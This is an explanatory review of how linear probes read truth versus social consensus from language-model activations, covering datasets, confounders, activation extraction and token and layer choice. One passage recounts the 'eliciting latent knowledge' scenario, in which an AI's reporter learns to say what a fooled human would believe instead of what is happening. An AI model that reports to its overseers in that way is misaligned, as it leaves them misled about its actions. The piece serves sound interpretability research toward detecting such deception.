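# Linear Probes for Truth and Social Consensus in Language Models: Data Size and Layer Choice

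## What a linear probe reads, and why truth and consensus need separate labels

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes as input the numbers inside a neural network, rather than the text or image the network is processing. Researchers use probes to find out what information a network holds at some point in its computation, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a picture contains a dog. Since about 2022, many have built probes for truth, which use the numbers a language model computes while processing a statement to score whether the statement is true. The same technique works with other labels, such as consensus, meaning whether people accept the statement. Most true statements in a typical dataset are also widely accepted, so a probe built for truth can easily end up detecting consensus instead.

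### From a sentence to an activation

A language model first splits a statement such as "The city of Toronto is in Canada." into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. If each word is one token, this sentence has eight tokens, including the full stop, though real models often split words further. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe two steps in each layer. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network transforms each token's vector separately. Each layer adds its results to the vector instead of replacing it. The running total for a token is its residual stream, and its value after a given layer is the token's activation at that layer. A model with 40 layers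 produces 320 activations for this sentence, each typically thousands of numbers long.

Information only flows forwards through the sentence, so the activations at "Toronto" can't reflect, in any layer, how the sentence ends or whether it is true. The whole claim is available at "Canada" and at the full stop. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found evidence that models collect it there. They ran a model on a false sentence about Chicago, replaced single activations with the corresponding ones from the true sentence about Toronto, and checked whether the model became more likely to call the statement true. Activations over the last word and the full stop were among those that had an effect when replaced.

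### The score, and how to grade it

Write h for one activation. A linear probe computes

s = w·h + b

where w is a list of weights, one for each coordinate of h, and b is a single number. The dot means: multiply coordinate by coordinate and add up. With only three coordinates, h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.2 give s = 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.2 = 0.7. A score above zero counts as "true" and a score below zero as "false". Geometrically, w picks out a direction in the space of activations and the score measures how far along it an activation lies, while b only moves the cut-off.

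Fitting a probe means choosing w and b, usually from labelled examples, while the language model stays fixed. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers, which measure the temperature at many places without changing it.

A more elaborate classifier might get more answers right, but it would then be hard to tell whether the model or the classifier had worked them out. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews a check by Hewitt and Liang, who train the probe again on random labels, which it can only get right by memorising, and subtract its performance on these from its performance on the real labels. Linear probes tend to do well on this measure, while more flexible ones tend to do badly. The check suits properties of single words, but it is less clear how to apply it to whole sentences, so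 it supports linear probes for truth only indirectly.

Accuracy is the share of statements a probe classifies correctly, and it depends on the cut-off between scores counted as true and scores counted as false. If three true statements score 2.1, 0.7 and −0.3, and three false ones score 0.4, −0.5 and −1.2, a cut-off at zero classifies four of the six correctly, or 67%. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on the cut-off. It is the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. Here the true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means that every false statement scores higher than every true one.

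Adding 5 to all six scores drops accuracy to 50%, because the probe then classifies every statement as true, but the AUROC stays at 0.89. Such shifts happen in practice. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) note in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* that putting statements into a chat format shifts probe scores across the board, so they compare groups of statements rather than interpret the raw scores.

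The cosine similarity of two probes with weight vectors w₁ and w₂ is w₁·w₂ divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to right angles (with 4,096 coordinates, the typical cosine is about 0.016 in absolute value), so a cosine of 0.3 is far more overlap than chance would produce. Two probes with a low cosine can still give the same answers on actual statements if activations in the dataset that are high along one direction also tend to be high along the other.

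### From grammar to truth

Researchers used probes to study other properties before they used them to study truth. Belinkov traces the method to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical properties and aspects of meaning. Alain and Bengio proposed the same idea for image classifiers a year later. Much of the later probing work on language models was about grammar.

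Several probes for truth appeared in 2022 and 2023, and *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) summarises them. Contrast-consistent search, from 2022, looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores, without using truth labels. Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on labelled true and false statements. Li and colleagues shifted a model's activations along a truth direction while it was answering, to make its answers more accurate.

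Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) soon challenged Azaria and Mitchell's approach in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They trained probes in the same manner on affirmative sentences and tested them on negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of the six probes did worse than chance, because they had learned something that matched truth in the training sentences but not in the negated ones. Marks and Tegmark responded with cleaner datasets that included negations, and argued that large enough models do represent truth along a direction. By 2024, Bürger and colleagues had a classifier that separated true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy on a test set of clear truths and lies, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) still cites Levinstein and Herrmann's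 critique as a reason to rank probes by how they perform on unfamiliar data.

### Two labels for every statement

The problem with negation is fairly easy to fix by writing more sentences that contain "not". Herrmann and Levinstein expect other properties that coincide with truth to be harder to remove, and consensus is probably the hardest.

A truth label records whether a statement is correct according to the dataset's reference source, for instance a table of cities and countries. A consensus label records whether a named population, at a named time, mostly accepts the statement. Neither label fixes the other, so there are four combinations. For educated Europeans around the year 1600 they look like this:

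| Statement | Truth label | Consensus label |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon orbits the Earth. | True | Believed |
| The Earth orbits the Sun. | True | Disbelieved |
| The Sun orbits the Earth. | False | Believed |
| The Earth is flat. | False | Disbelieved |

The two statements about the Earth and the Sun are discordant, meaning that their truth and consensus labels differ. If we change the population to adults today, both consensus labels flip but the truth labels don't change, so the table no longer contains any discordant statements. A consensus label is therefore incomplete without a population and a date. For a present-day population, popular misconceptions are the natural place to look for discordant statements, but only a survey can establish that most people hold a particular misconception.

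Sturgeon and colleagues built their data on a similar table. For each of 15 historical characters, they collected statements that are false today but that the character would have accepted (for Darwin, "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves") and equally false statements on matched topics that the character would have rejected. Since both groups are false, truth can't explain a difference in their probe scores. The acceptance labels describe one imagined person rather than a population, and they depend on what language models learned about the period, because language models wrote and audited the statements.

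### How a truth probe ends up reading consensus

Suppose that every training statement is either true and believed or false and disbelieved. Then the truth labels and consensus labels are identical, so any fitting procedure will return the same w and b for both. Adding more statements of the same kind won't change that.

In ordinary datasets, most true statements are also widely believed, and Levinstein and Herrmann explain why. Someone has to label the training statements with confidence, which rules out disputed claims such as whether a $15 minimum wage would raise unemployment. The settled facts that remain are mostly ones people accept. On such data, they argue, a probe could do very well by reading "true and commonly believed" or "believed by most Westerners". Labelling mistakes make the problem worse. Azaria and Mitchell's science dataset contained the sentence that humans have five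 senses, which is widely believed but not unambiguously true. If the dataset labels it true, a probe that reads common belief is scored as correct.

Training a probe without labels doesn't help separate truth from consensus. Contrast-consistent search relies on a statement and its negation having opposite truth values, but negating a statement also tends to flip whether most people believe it. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar et al., 2023) proves the more general point that arbitrary features, not just knowledge, can satisfy the method's consistency condition.

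Before anyone built these probes, Christiano, Cotra and Xu described the same problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The system may have predicted that a thief will tamper with the camera, so that the picture looks fine even though the diamond is gone. To find out what is really happening, its owners train an add-on, the reporter, to answer questions about the vault, using cases simple enough for people to know the answers. This training could produce a "direct translator", which puts the system's own information into human terms, or a "human simulator", which predicts what a person watching the video would conclude. The two give identical answers on every training case and differ only where people would be fooled. If the human labellers made mistakes, training would favour the human simulator,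 because it would reproduce those mistakes.

A truth probe and a consensus probe roughly correspond to these two reporters. The analogy is limited because a linear probe cannot simulate anybody. It adds up weighted numbers, so it can read what people would say only if the model has already computed something close to that. Language models probably do hold such information, because they learn by predicting text that people wrote, and what people write depends on what they believe. Schouten and colleagues call their probes "belief probes" and acknowledge that it is difficult to separate a model's beliefs, if it has any, from commonly held ones.

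Confusing truth with consensus is harmless for everyday facts, but it matters where people are wrong or can't check, which is where a truth probe would be most useful. Discordant statements, for which the truth and consensus labels differ, reveal the confusion. Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, used the same logic with models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They graded probes only on examples where Bob's answer differed from the correct one, so an AUROC of 1 meant that a probe's scores matched the correct answers and an AUROC of 0 meant that they matched Bob's. Likewise, on a set of purely discordant statements, the consensus label is the truth label reversed, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.2 for truth has an AUROC of 0.8 for consensus.

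A probe might also follow the beliefs of a character the model is playing. If that character is a conspiracy theorist, those beliefs may match neither the facts nor what most people think. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines this case.

### Readable is not the same as used

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that a weighted sum can extract. Belinkov's main criticism of probing is that this doesn't show whether the model uses that information. The probe is trained separately from the model, and its accuracy measures only how well the activations correlate with the labels.

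Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) showed in *Amnesic Probing* that a linear probe can detect information the model doesn't depend on. They worked with BERT, an earlier language model, and erased from its activations whatever a linear probe could use to detect a given property. A probe could tell where phrases began with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer, yet erasing that information left BERT's word-prediction accuracy unchanged at 94%. Erasing fine-grained parts of speech cut that accuracy to 12%, but erasing the same number of random directions cut it to 56%, so part of the drop came from general damage to the activations. Across six properties, how accurately a probe could detect a property was not reliably related to how much the model depended on it.

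Levinstein and Herrmann make the same point with a story about an uncle who gives stock tips and is always wrong. Someone who reverses every tip will predict the market well. Those forecasts depend entirely on the uncle, but none of them match what he thinks. A probe can likewise predict whether statements are true from a model's activations without measuring what the model believes. It is trained to match the labels using any pattern in the activations that helps, so if it gives a statement a 90% probability of being true, that may not be the model's own degree of confidence.

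Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling a model's internal representation a "belief", each of which a model can meet to varying degrees. The representation should be accurate on matters where the model ought to be right. It should be coherent, so that it doesn't represent both a statement and its negation as true. It should be uniform, working the same way for cities as for arithmetic. And the model should use it in producing its output. Accuracy on a test set is evidence only for the first standard. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand for what probes and behavioural tests show together.

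Evidence on whether models use truth directions when they answer is mixed. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) cites work in which altering activations along a truth direction shifted a model towards truthful answers, and other work in which a model's answers sometimes contradicted what a probe read from its activations. Likewise, a consensus probe can show that what a population accepts is recoverable from the activations without showing that the model uses this information when it answers.

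## Building statement sets for truth and for consensus

Labels determine what a probe can learn, so the statements need clear labels. For truth, most researchers start from Marks and Tegmark's collection. Each dataset in it has one topic and one template, so the statements within a dataset differ in little besides the facts they assert.

### Statements with clear truth labels

The "cities" dataset uses the template "The city of [city] is in [country]". Marks and Tegmark took cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants from a public list, then dropped city-states, cities that share a name with another on the list, and cities in less familiar countries. Each city appears once with the right country and once with a wrong one. Marks and Tegmark drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements. China has many large cities, so without this step "China"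 would end far more true statements than false ones, and a probe could score well by detecting the word.

A second dataset adds "not" to every cities statement, which reverses its truth label. A similar pair of datasets covers Spanish vocabulary, with statements such as "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" (false) and their negations. The comparisons take the form "x is larger than y", where x and y are number words from fifty-one to ninety-nine, excluding multiples of ten. That leaves 45 numbers and 45 × 44 = 1,980 ordered pairs. Another dataset contains the same pairs with "smaller".

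The conjunctions join two cities statements in the form "It is the case both that … and that …". If each statement were true 50% of the time, only a quarter of the conjunctions would be true. Marks and Tegmark therefore make each statement true with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71, so that half of the conjunctions are true. For "either … or" statements they use 0.29, so that both parts are false, and the whole statement is therefore false, 50% of the time. They draw the two statements independently, so the truth of one doesn't help a probe predict the truth of the other.

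Marks and Tegmark chose facts that their models had very likely learned. This matters because, as *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, a dataset's labels may not match what a model has learned. If Bissau never appeared in a model's training data, the model has no information about whether a statement about the city is true, so a probe can't extract any. The paper argues for a third class, "neither", for such statements. This is a bigger problem for discordant statements than for statements about capital cities, because the model must have learned something that most people get wrong.

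The collection also includes three messier datasets from other researchers. One of them, CommonClaim, shows how easily a consensus label can be mistaken for a truth label. It consists of statements that GPT-3 wrote and people labelled as true, false or neither. Marks and Tegmark kept 4,450 on which the labellers agreed, including "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", which was labelled true. Because these labels record what a few people agreed on, they can be used to check that a truth probe works on varied sentences, but not to tell whether it detects truth or consensus. The template datasets can't be used for that either, because Marks and Tegmark kept to uncontroversial facts and didn't try to separate true statements from widely believed ones.

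### Probable text and true text

The datasets did separate truth from a different confounder, the probability of the text. A model that predicts text surely holds information about how probable a sentence is, and true sentences are often probable. The correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability LLaMA-2-70B gives it is 0.85 in the cities dataset and 0.95 in the Spanish vocabulary dataset. Negation reverses the relationship. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. The correlations for the two negated datasets are −0.63 and −0.89.

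The "likely" dataset isolates probability, using 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens that LLaMA-13B generated. Each passage ends with either the model's most probable token or its 100th most probable. The passages are texts such as product descriptions and programming questions rather than factual claims, so a probe trained on them learns to distinguish probable from improbable text. Such probes classified the Spanish vocabulary dataset accurately but did worse than chance on datasets where probable statements tend to be false. A truth probe that succeeds on both kinds of dataset must therefore rely on something besides probability.

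The labels in this dataset depend on how one model ranks tokens. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) reuses the dataset to train probes on Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model that may rank the same tokens differently. A strict control would require regenerating the passages with the model being probed.

Consensus is probably harder to separate from probability than truth is. People tend to write what they believe, so a model may well assign a higher probability to a popular misconception than to its correction. A probe trained on consensus labels could then be detecting probability instead. It takes little compute to record the log probability of every statement and report how it correlates with each label, as Marks and Tegmark did for truth.

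### When the two labels mostly agree

Suppose we collect 1,000 statements, half of them true, and the truth and consensus labels agree on 950:

| | Believed | Disbelieved |
|---|---|---|
| True | 475 | 25 |
| False | 25 | 475 |

A probe that detects only consensus labels every believed statement true and every disbelieved one false. It gets 950 of the 1,000 statements right, so it scores 95% on truth with no information about truth beyond what consensus provides. A probe that detects truth but makes random mistakes on one statement in twenty also scores 95%.

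A second set has 250 statements in each of the four cells. The consensus probe correctly classifies the 250 true and believed statements and the 250 false and disbelieved ones, but misclassifies the other 500. Its accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing, while the noisy truth probe still scores 95%. The second set also reveals mixed cases. A probe that is always correct when the labels agree but only 60% accurate when they differ scores 98% on the first set and 80% on the second. Reporting accuracy separately for each cell shows the pattern even when the cells are unequal in size.

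Balance matters in training as well as in testing. In the first set, a probe trained on truth labels loses very little accuracy by relying on consensus. In the balanced set, whether people believe a statement doesn't predict whether it is true, so the probe gains nothing by relying on consensus. Likewise, a probe trained on consensus labels gains nothing there by relying on truth.

### Falsehoods that people used to believe

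The hard part is filling the two discordant cells. Sturgeon and colleagues did it by turning to the past, where superseded theories provide plenty of false statements that educated people accepted. They sorted their statements into eight categories:

| Category | True today? | Would the character accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Era-believed | No | Yes |
| Era-false | No | No |
| Era-true | Yes | Yes |
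| Era-disbelieved | Yes | No |
| Modern-true | Yes | Could not have known it |
| Modern-false | No | Could not have known it |
| Egregiously false | No | No |
| Time-independent | Yes | Yes |

The four "era" categories correspond to the four combinations of truth and consensus. The two "modern" categories contain claims on which a population may have no view. People in 1882, for example, neither believed nor disbelieved claims about DNA. The last two categories are controls that all the characters share, made up of trivially false claims and of simple facts that people in any period would accept.

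The language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 statements per category for each character, and a later version, Claude Opus 4.7, audited them. About half concern the character's own field (for Darwin, subjects such as geology and fossils) and half concern general knowledge of the time. Each statement had to be a simple declarative sentence of under 30 words that makes sense on its own. The prompt banned hedges like "approximately", the first person, and openings such as "Scientists agree that". Banning such openings is especially important for consensus, because they reveal the label. For era-believed statements, the prompt also excluded religious claims, matters of taste, anything still debatable, and anything already debunked by the character's time.

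The main comparison, between era-believed and era-false statements, works only if the two groups differ solely in whether the character would have accepted them. Sturgeon and colleagues describe the groups as topic-matched, but the matching is loose. The prompt for era-false statements specifies claims related to the character's era and field, without pairing each one with a particular era-believed statement. The era-believed prompt also specifies superseded theories and genuine misconceptions, while the era-false prompt's suggestions include fabricated historical events, so a probe could separate the groups partly by distinguishing theories from events.

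Pairing statements one by one would be stricter. "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" could be paired with "Light from the Sun reaches the Earth instantly", which is also false and about light, but which physicists had rejected long before 1882. For a different experiment in the same paper, Sturgeon and colleagues asked a language model for pairs of statements on the same subject, one true and one false. Era-disbelieved statements, such as germ theory for someone living before the 1850s, are harder to match. Sturgeon and colleagues did not match them to era-true statements, and warn that comparisons between these two categories may be more confounded.

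### Where consensus labels come from

The most direct way to find out whether people accept a statement is to ask them. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025), 2,046 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, rated 4,407 English statements. Each person rated 50 statements, so each statement received about 23 ratings. For each statement, people said whether they agreed with it and whether they thought most other people would agree.

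The answers to these questions can differ. For "An accountant is good at mathematics and logic", 89% agreed but 100% thought that most others would. A consensus label should record agreement, since the second question measures what people think the consensus is. Nguyen and colleagues also calculate a combined "commonsensicality" score for each statement, but it isn't suitable as a label because unanimity in either direction raises it. A statement that 86% of people accept and one that 86% reject get the same score for consensus.

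With 23 ratings, a majority can easily arise by chance. Twelve of 21 people (57%) agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up". The 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 37% to 75%, so labeling the statement "believed" is little better than a guess. It makes sense to keep only statements with a clear majority either way, or to train the probe to predict the agreement rate itself. The raters were also all English-speaking online workers, whose views may not be typical of other people.

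These statements would need further work before they could be used to separate truth from consensus. Raters classed 2,805 of them as opinions, such as "Never go on trips with anyone you do not love", which have no truth label. Someone would have to check the other 1,602 against a reference source to label them. Few are likely to be discordant, because people tend to agree about simple facts.

Surveys of misconceptions are a better source of discordant statements. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) cites work by Meinz and colleagues that found human belief rates of 63% and 51% for psychological myths. Four language models, asked neutrally, accepted between 8% and 24%. These myths are close to ideal because many people believe them, while the models mostly appear to have the correct information. But with an average of 51%, some individual myths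 probably lack majority support, so each myth needs its own belief rate.

Lists of misconceptions without survey data are much easier to find. The best known in this field is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote to measure how often models repeat human falsehoods. It shows which false answers they considered common or tempting, but not whether most people in any named population would give them. Many familiar "common misconceptions" may be minority beliefs by now, partly because such lists are popular. If we labelled them all as believed, a good consensus probe would score worse for correctly disagreeing with the labels.

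The cheapest option is to ask a language model, but the wording of the question matters a lot. In a pilot for *Social Bias in Chinese Large Language Models under Social Media Expressions* (2026), 80% of a model's answers scored 2 or lower when it was asked how plausible a statement was. This fell to 47% when it was asked what proportion of people in society hold the view. The form of the answer matters too. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) reports that the distribution of opinion a model states in words is closer in shape to survey data than the probabilities it gives to each answer, which tend to concentrate on one or two options.

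Even so, the estimates are rough. Nguyen and colleagues treated each model's probability of answering "yes" as the share of a simulated population that would say "yes", and compared the resulting commonsensicality scores with human scores. The correlation was 0.43 for the best of 35 models and only 0.13 for GPT-4o, while two random halves of the human sample correlated at 0.60. Asking the models to state a percentage might have worked better.

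For past populations, a model's guess may be the only available measure of consensus. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) checks models' accounts of how national values have changed against successive waves of the World Values Survey, and finds those accounts unreliable. No such survey exists for 1882, so nobody can check Sturgeon and colleagues' acceptance labels against measured opinion. The labels also reflect surviving texts, written mostly by educated people. Probing one language model with labels from another is also somewhat circular, because the two learned from similar text and may share the same mistakes about what Victorians thought.

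Training a linear probe on measured agreement rates is an obvious experiment, but a non-exhaustive search of the literature up to December 2026 found no published example. The closest work is *AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023), which trains a model on features from a language model to predict how individual Americans answered the General Social Survey, a long-running national poll. The model combines representations of the question, the respondent and the year, so it isn't a probe that predicts consensus from a single statement's activation.

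Two other papers suggest that models' internal representations contain information about populations' views. *The Culture Within* (2026) measured how far apart 43 countries lie in three models' internal representations, and found correlations of 0.28 to 0.54 with the countries' distances in the World Values Survey. Geographic distance alone had a correlation of 0.25 with the survey distances. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) used vectors inside a model to estimate how a population's votes divide between parties. Neither paper predicts whether people accept a given factual claim.

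### Checking the finished set

Each of the four cells should have the same number of statements, a similar mix of topics, similar sentence lengths and the same share of negations.

Negating a statement flips both its truth label and its consensus label, so a misconception and its negation fill both discordant cells. For Europeans in 1600, "The Sun orbits the Earth" was false but believed, and "The Sun does not orbit the Earth" was true but disbelieved. If we build the whole set from such pairs, every true discordant statement contains "not" and no false one does, so a probe that detects "not" will look like a perfect truth probe on the statements meant to test it. Adding "The Earth orbits the Sun" (true, disbelieved) and "The Earth does not orbit the Sun" (false, believed) fixes this, because each discordant cell then has one affirmative and one negated sentence.

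Duplicates can also inflate a probe's score. If the test set contains a paraphrase of a training statement, the probe can do well by recognising the topic. Exact copies are easy to remove automatically, but a language model asked for 120 misconceptions may return the same one in different words, so someone also has to check for near-copies. All versions of a fact, including its negation, should be in the same set, either training or test.

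The most informative check is to train a classifier on the text alone, without the language model's activations. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses a typical method, which counts the words and two-word phrases in each text, gives less weight to those that occur in many texts, and fits a linear classifier to the weighted counts. The paper treats a probe as evidence about a model's internal information only if it beats both this baseline and always giving the more common answer, and it reports the margin in percentage points.

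In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) ran a similar check on Marks and Tegmark's datasets. The text-only classifier was near chance on most of them but reached 97% to 99% accuracy on the number comparisons. It could do this because "larger than" statements containing "than ninety" are nearly always false, and those containing "than fifty" are nearly always true. A probe that gets 99% when trained and tested on these comparisons therefore shows almost nothing about what the model represents.

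Testing on a different dataset removed this advantage. When Garg trained the text-only classifier on the number comparisons and tested it on Spanish vocabulary, its accuracy was 49%, whereas Marks and Tegmark's probes reached up to 97%. After training on cities and negated cities, it got 50% on the negated vocabulary, against 96% to 99% for the probes, so wording can't explain the probes' accuracy in either test.

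If a set is labeled for both truth and consensus, the text-only classifier should fail to predict either label. This is harder to achieve for consensus, because words like "aether" and "miasma" mark a statement as something Victorians believed. Sturgeon and colleagues' probe separated era-believed from era-false statements with 95% accuracy, but that result is difficult to interpret without knowing how accurately a text-only classifier would separate them. Using the same terms in both era-believed and era-false statements helps.

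If the classifier fails, the statements may still differ in ways it cannot detect. Garg points out that a stronger text classifier might find cues that a simple one misses, and word counts would not reveal that one group of sentences is more probable than another, so the log probabilities are also worth recording. If the classifier succeeds, the words with the largest weights usually show what went wrong. After rewriting or dropping the statements that contain them, we should retrain the classifier and test it on statements we did not use in the repair, because we may have removed only the cues that happened to matter in one sample.

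## Running statements through the model and recording activations

Once the statements have labels, the next step is to run each one through the language model and save the vectors it computes. This takes five steps:

1. Split each statement into tokens with the model's own tokeniser, which converts every token to an ID number.
2. Group the statements into batches that the hardware can process in parallel. Fill up the shorter ones with padding tokens so that every row in a batch has the same length, and supply a mask that excludes the padding from attention.
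3. Run the model once on each batch, with its weights frozen and without generating any text. This single pass computes the activation of every token at every layer.
4. For each statement, copy the activation of one chosen token, usually the last, at every layer.
5. Save these vectors with the statement's ID, its truth label and its consensus label.

The truth probe and the consensus probe can use the same saved vectors, because only the labels differ.

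Two mistakes are easy to miss because neither produces an error message. The first is saving the activation at the last position when padding comes after the statement, because in a short statement's row that position holds a padding token. Padding on the left avoids this. The second is sorting the statements by length to reduce padding without sorting the labels the same way. If only some batches are out of order, the probe just looks mediocre. A quick check for both mistakes is to run a few statements one at a time, without padding, and compare the results with the saved vectors and labels.

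Layer numbers need care because some programs start counting at 0 and others at 1. When Sturgeon and colleagues extracted activations from one model with two programs, layer 31 in one matched layer 32 in the other (cosine similarity above 0.9999).

### Storage and number precision

Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probes on 1,600 statements. Their larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, has 80 layers, and each activation has 8,192 coordinates. At two bytes per number, one token per statement takes up

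1,600 × 80 × 8,192 × 2 = 2,097,152,000 bytes,

or about 2.1 GB. Saving every token of 12-token statements would take about 25 GB, while a single layer for one token takes only 26 MB. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, saved only every fifth layer of the same model, which would cut the 2.1 GB to about 0.4 GB. For a set of this size, it makes sense to save every layer and decide later which one to use.

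Activations can be stored at two bytes per number, but calculations may need more precision. The usual two-byte format, bfloat16, keeps only two or three significant digits. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) describes a probe that computed one score per class and chose the class with the higher score. The scores contained a term in the thousands but differed by only about 1. Neighbouring bfloat16 values of that size are 8 to 16 apart, so rounding erased the difference, and a version of the probe that used averaged activations scored near chance. The paper's corrected results use four-byte numbers. Converting the saved activations to four bytes per number before fitting a probe avoids this problem.

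### Why most probes read the final full stop

Attention only carries information forwards, so only the last token can draw on the whole statement. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) give this as their reason for reading the last token's activations in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. Every statement in their datasets ends in a full stop.

The shared full stop helps because an activation also contains information about its own token. If one statement ends in "Canada" and another in "China", their last activations differ partly because the words differ. Marks and Tegmark saw this when they read activations at the last word instead of the punctuation. In plots of the two directions along which the activations varied most, statements ending in "China" sometimes clustered together whether or not they were true. Ending every statement in the same token reduces this problem but doesn't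 remove it, because the country can still affect the activation at the full stop through attention.

The last token is worth checking because it may not be the same for every statement. Some tokenisers merge a closing quotation mark and a full stop into one token, so "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'." may end in a different token from a statement about a city. Consensus statements also often come from several sources, which may punctuate them differently. If most of the believed statements come from a survey that leaves out full stops and most of the disbelieved ones come from a list that includes them, a probe can predict the consensus label from the punctuation.

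### Residual stream or attention heads

The vectors in the procedure above come from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds. Another option is to record what individual parts of a layer add. Attention consists of several units called heads, each of which gathers information from earlier tokens in its own way. If x is a token's residual stream, attention changes it to

x + (output of head 1) + (output of head 2) + …

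In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained a separate linear probe on every attention head of LLaMA-7B, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each. They joined TruthfulQA questions to their true and false answers, making 5,918 pairs, and recorded each head's activations at the last token. Probes on many heads did no better than chance, but the best, on a head in layer 14, reached 83.3% accuracy.

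Luck can't explain 83.3% accuracy on a validation set of nearly 1,200 pairs, even though some of the 1,024 heads will do well by chance. Two other features of the experiment make the result look better than it is. Li and colleagues compared it with a baseline of 50%, but TruthfulQA has more false answers than true ones (4.1 against 3.2 per question on average), so always answering "false" would score about 56%. They also split the pairs at random, so different answers to the same question could appear in both training and validation.

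Head outputs are useful for finding where in a layer some information enters the residual stream, and Li and colleagues used them to choose which heads to alter. A layer's 32 head outputs have 128 coordinates each, or 4,096 in total, so they take as much space as the residual stream. For a probe that only has to score statements, the residual stream is simpler because it contains what all the heads so far have added and has only one vector per layer to test.

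### Averaging the tokens, or scoring each one

A probe can read the average activation over all the tokens in a statement instead of the last token's activation. For short statements, this tends to dilute the information about truth. "The city of Toronto is in Canada." and "The city of Toronto is in Poland." have identical activations through the word "in", because each activation depends only on its own token and the ones before it. If each sentence has eight tokens, only two of the eight vectors in the average differ. The other six add variation that depends on the city, which by itself is irrelevant to truth.

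Even so, Ying and colleagues chose the average. Probes trained on it transferred better between different kinds of truth than probes trained on the last token or on all tokens separately. However, they tested every probe on averages, which put probes trained on last tokens at a disadvantage. They also wanted a probe that would work on a model's own longer responses, where a falsehood can occur anywhere. For one-sentence statements, the last token is a sensible default, and saving the average as well only doubles the storage.

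*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* objects to relying on any fixed position. In "Boston is in the US.", the claim is complete once the country appears, and nothing guarantees that information about its truth reaches the full stop intact. The paper's alternative, sAwMIL, treats a statement as a bag of activations, one per token. The label applies to the bag, and the method has to find out which tokens matter. To build a probe for "true", it

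1. fits a linear classifier to whole bags, so that at least some tokens in each true statement score high and all tokens in the other statements score low;
2. relabels the individual tokens, counting a token as positive only if it is among the highest-scoring and belongs to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia";
3. fits an ordinary linear classifier to the relabelled tokens.

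The paper trains three such probes, for "true", "false" and "neither", and combines their scores into three probabilities. Conformal prediction then uses labelled examples to turn the scores into a set of possible labels that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%. If the set contains both "true" and "false", the prediction is uncertain.

The tests covered 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters and three new datasets on city locations, uses of medicines and word meanings. The "neither" statements were about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Probes trained only to separate true from false at the last token often confidently classified these statements as true or false. All the last-token probes also did worse when they were applied to every token and the highest score was used, while sAwMIL did about equally well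 either way. sAwMIL also transferred best to datasets it wasn't trained on.

These results support adding a third class more strongly than they support reading every token. A three-class probe trained only on last tokens did about as well as sAwMIL when tested on last tokens, although it transferred less well. Scoring every token is also an unfair test of a probe trained only on the last one. Because the "neither" statements contain made-up names, a probe could be detecting strange words rather than the model's lack of information. Statements about real but obscure towns would make a harder test.

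The paper also concludes that models don't represent truth and falsehood as opposites, because the cosine between the "true" and "false" directions was above −1, the value for exact opposites, on all three datasets. But training each probe against the other two classes can produce this result even when truth and falsehood are opposites. Suppose the average true statement lies at (1, 0), the average false one at (−1, 0) and the average "neither" at (0, 1), so that true and false are opposites along the first axis. The direction from the midpoint of the other two classes is (1.5, −0.5) for the true class and (−1.5, −0.5) for the false class, and the cosine between these directions is −0.8. So the finding shows that "neither" has a direction of its own, but it doesn't rule out a single axis running from false to true.

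There is better evidence that sAwMIL's "true" direction affects what models write. The paper shifted activations along this direction just before the final word or phrase of a statement, then measured how much more the probability of the correct ending changed than that of a random ending. The standardised effect was 0.44, compared with 0.16 for a mass-mean direction, which runs from the average activation of false statements to that of true ones. Another last-token method, which fits separate directions for truth and polarity, reached 0.41, so a method doesn't need to score every token to find a direction with a large effect.

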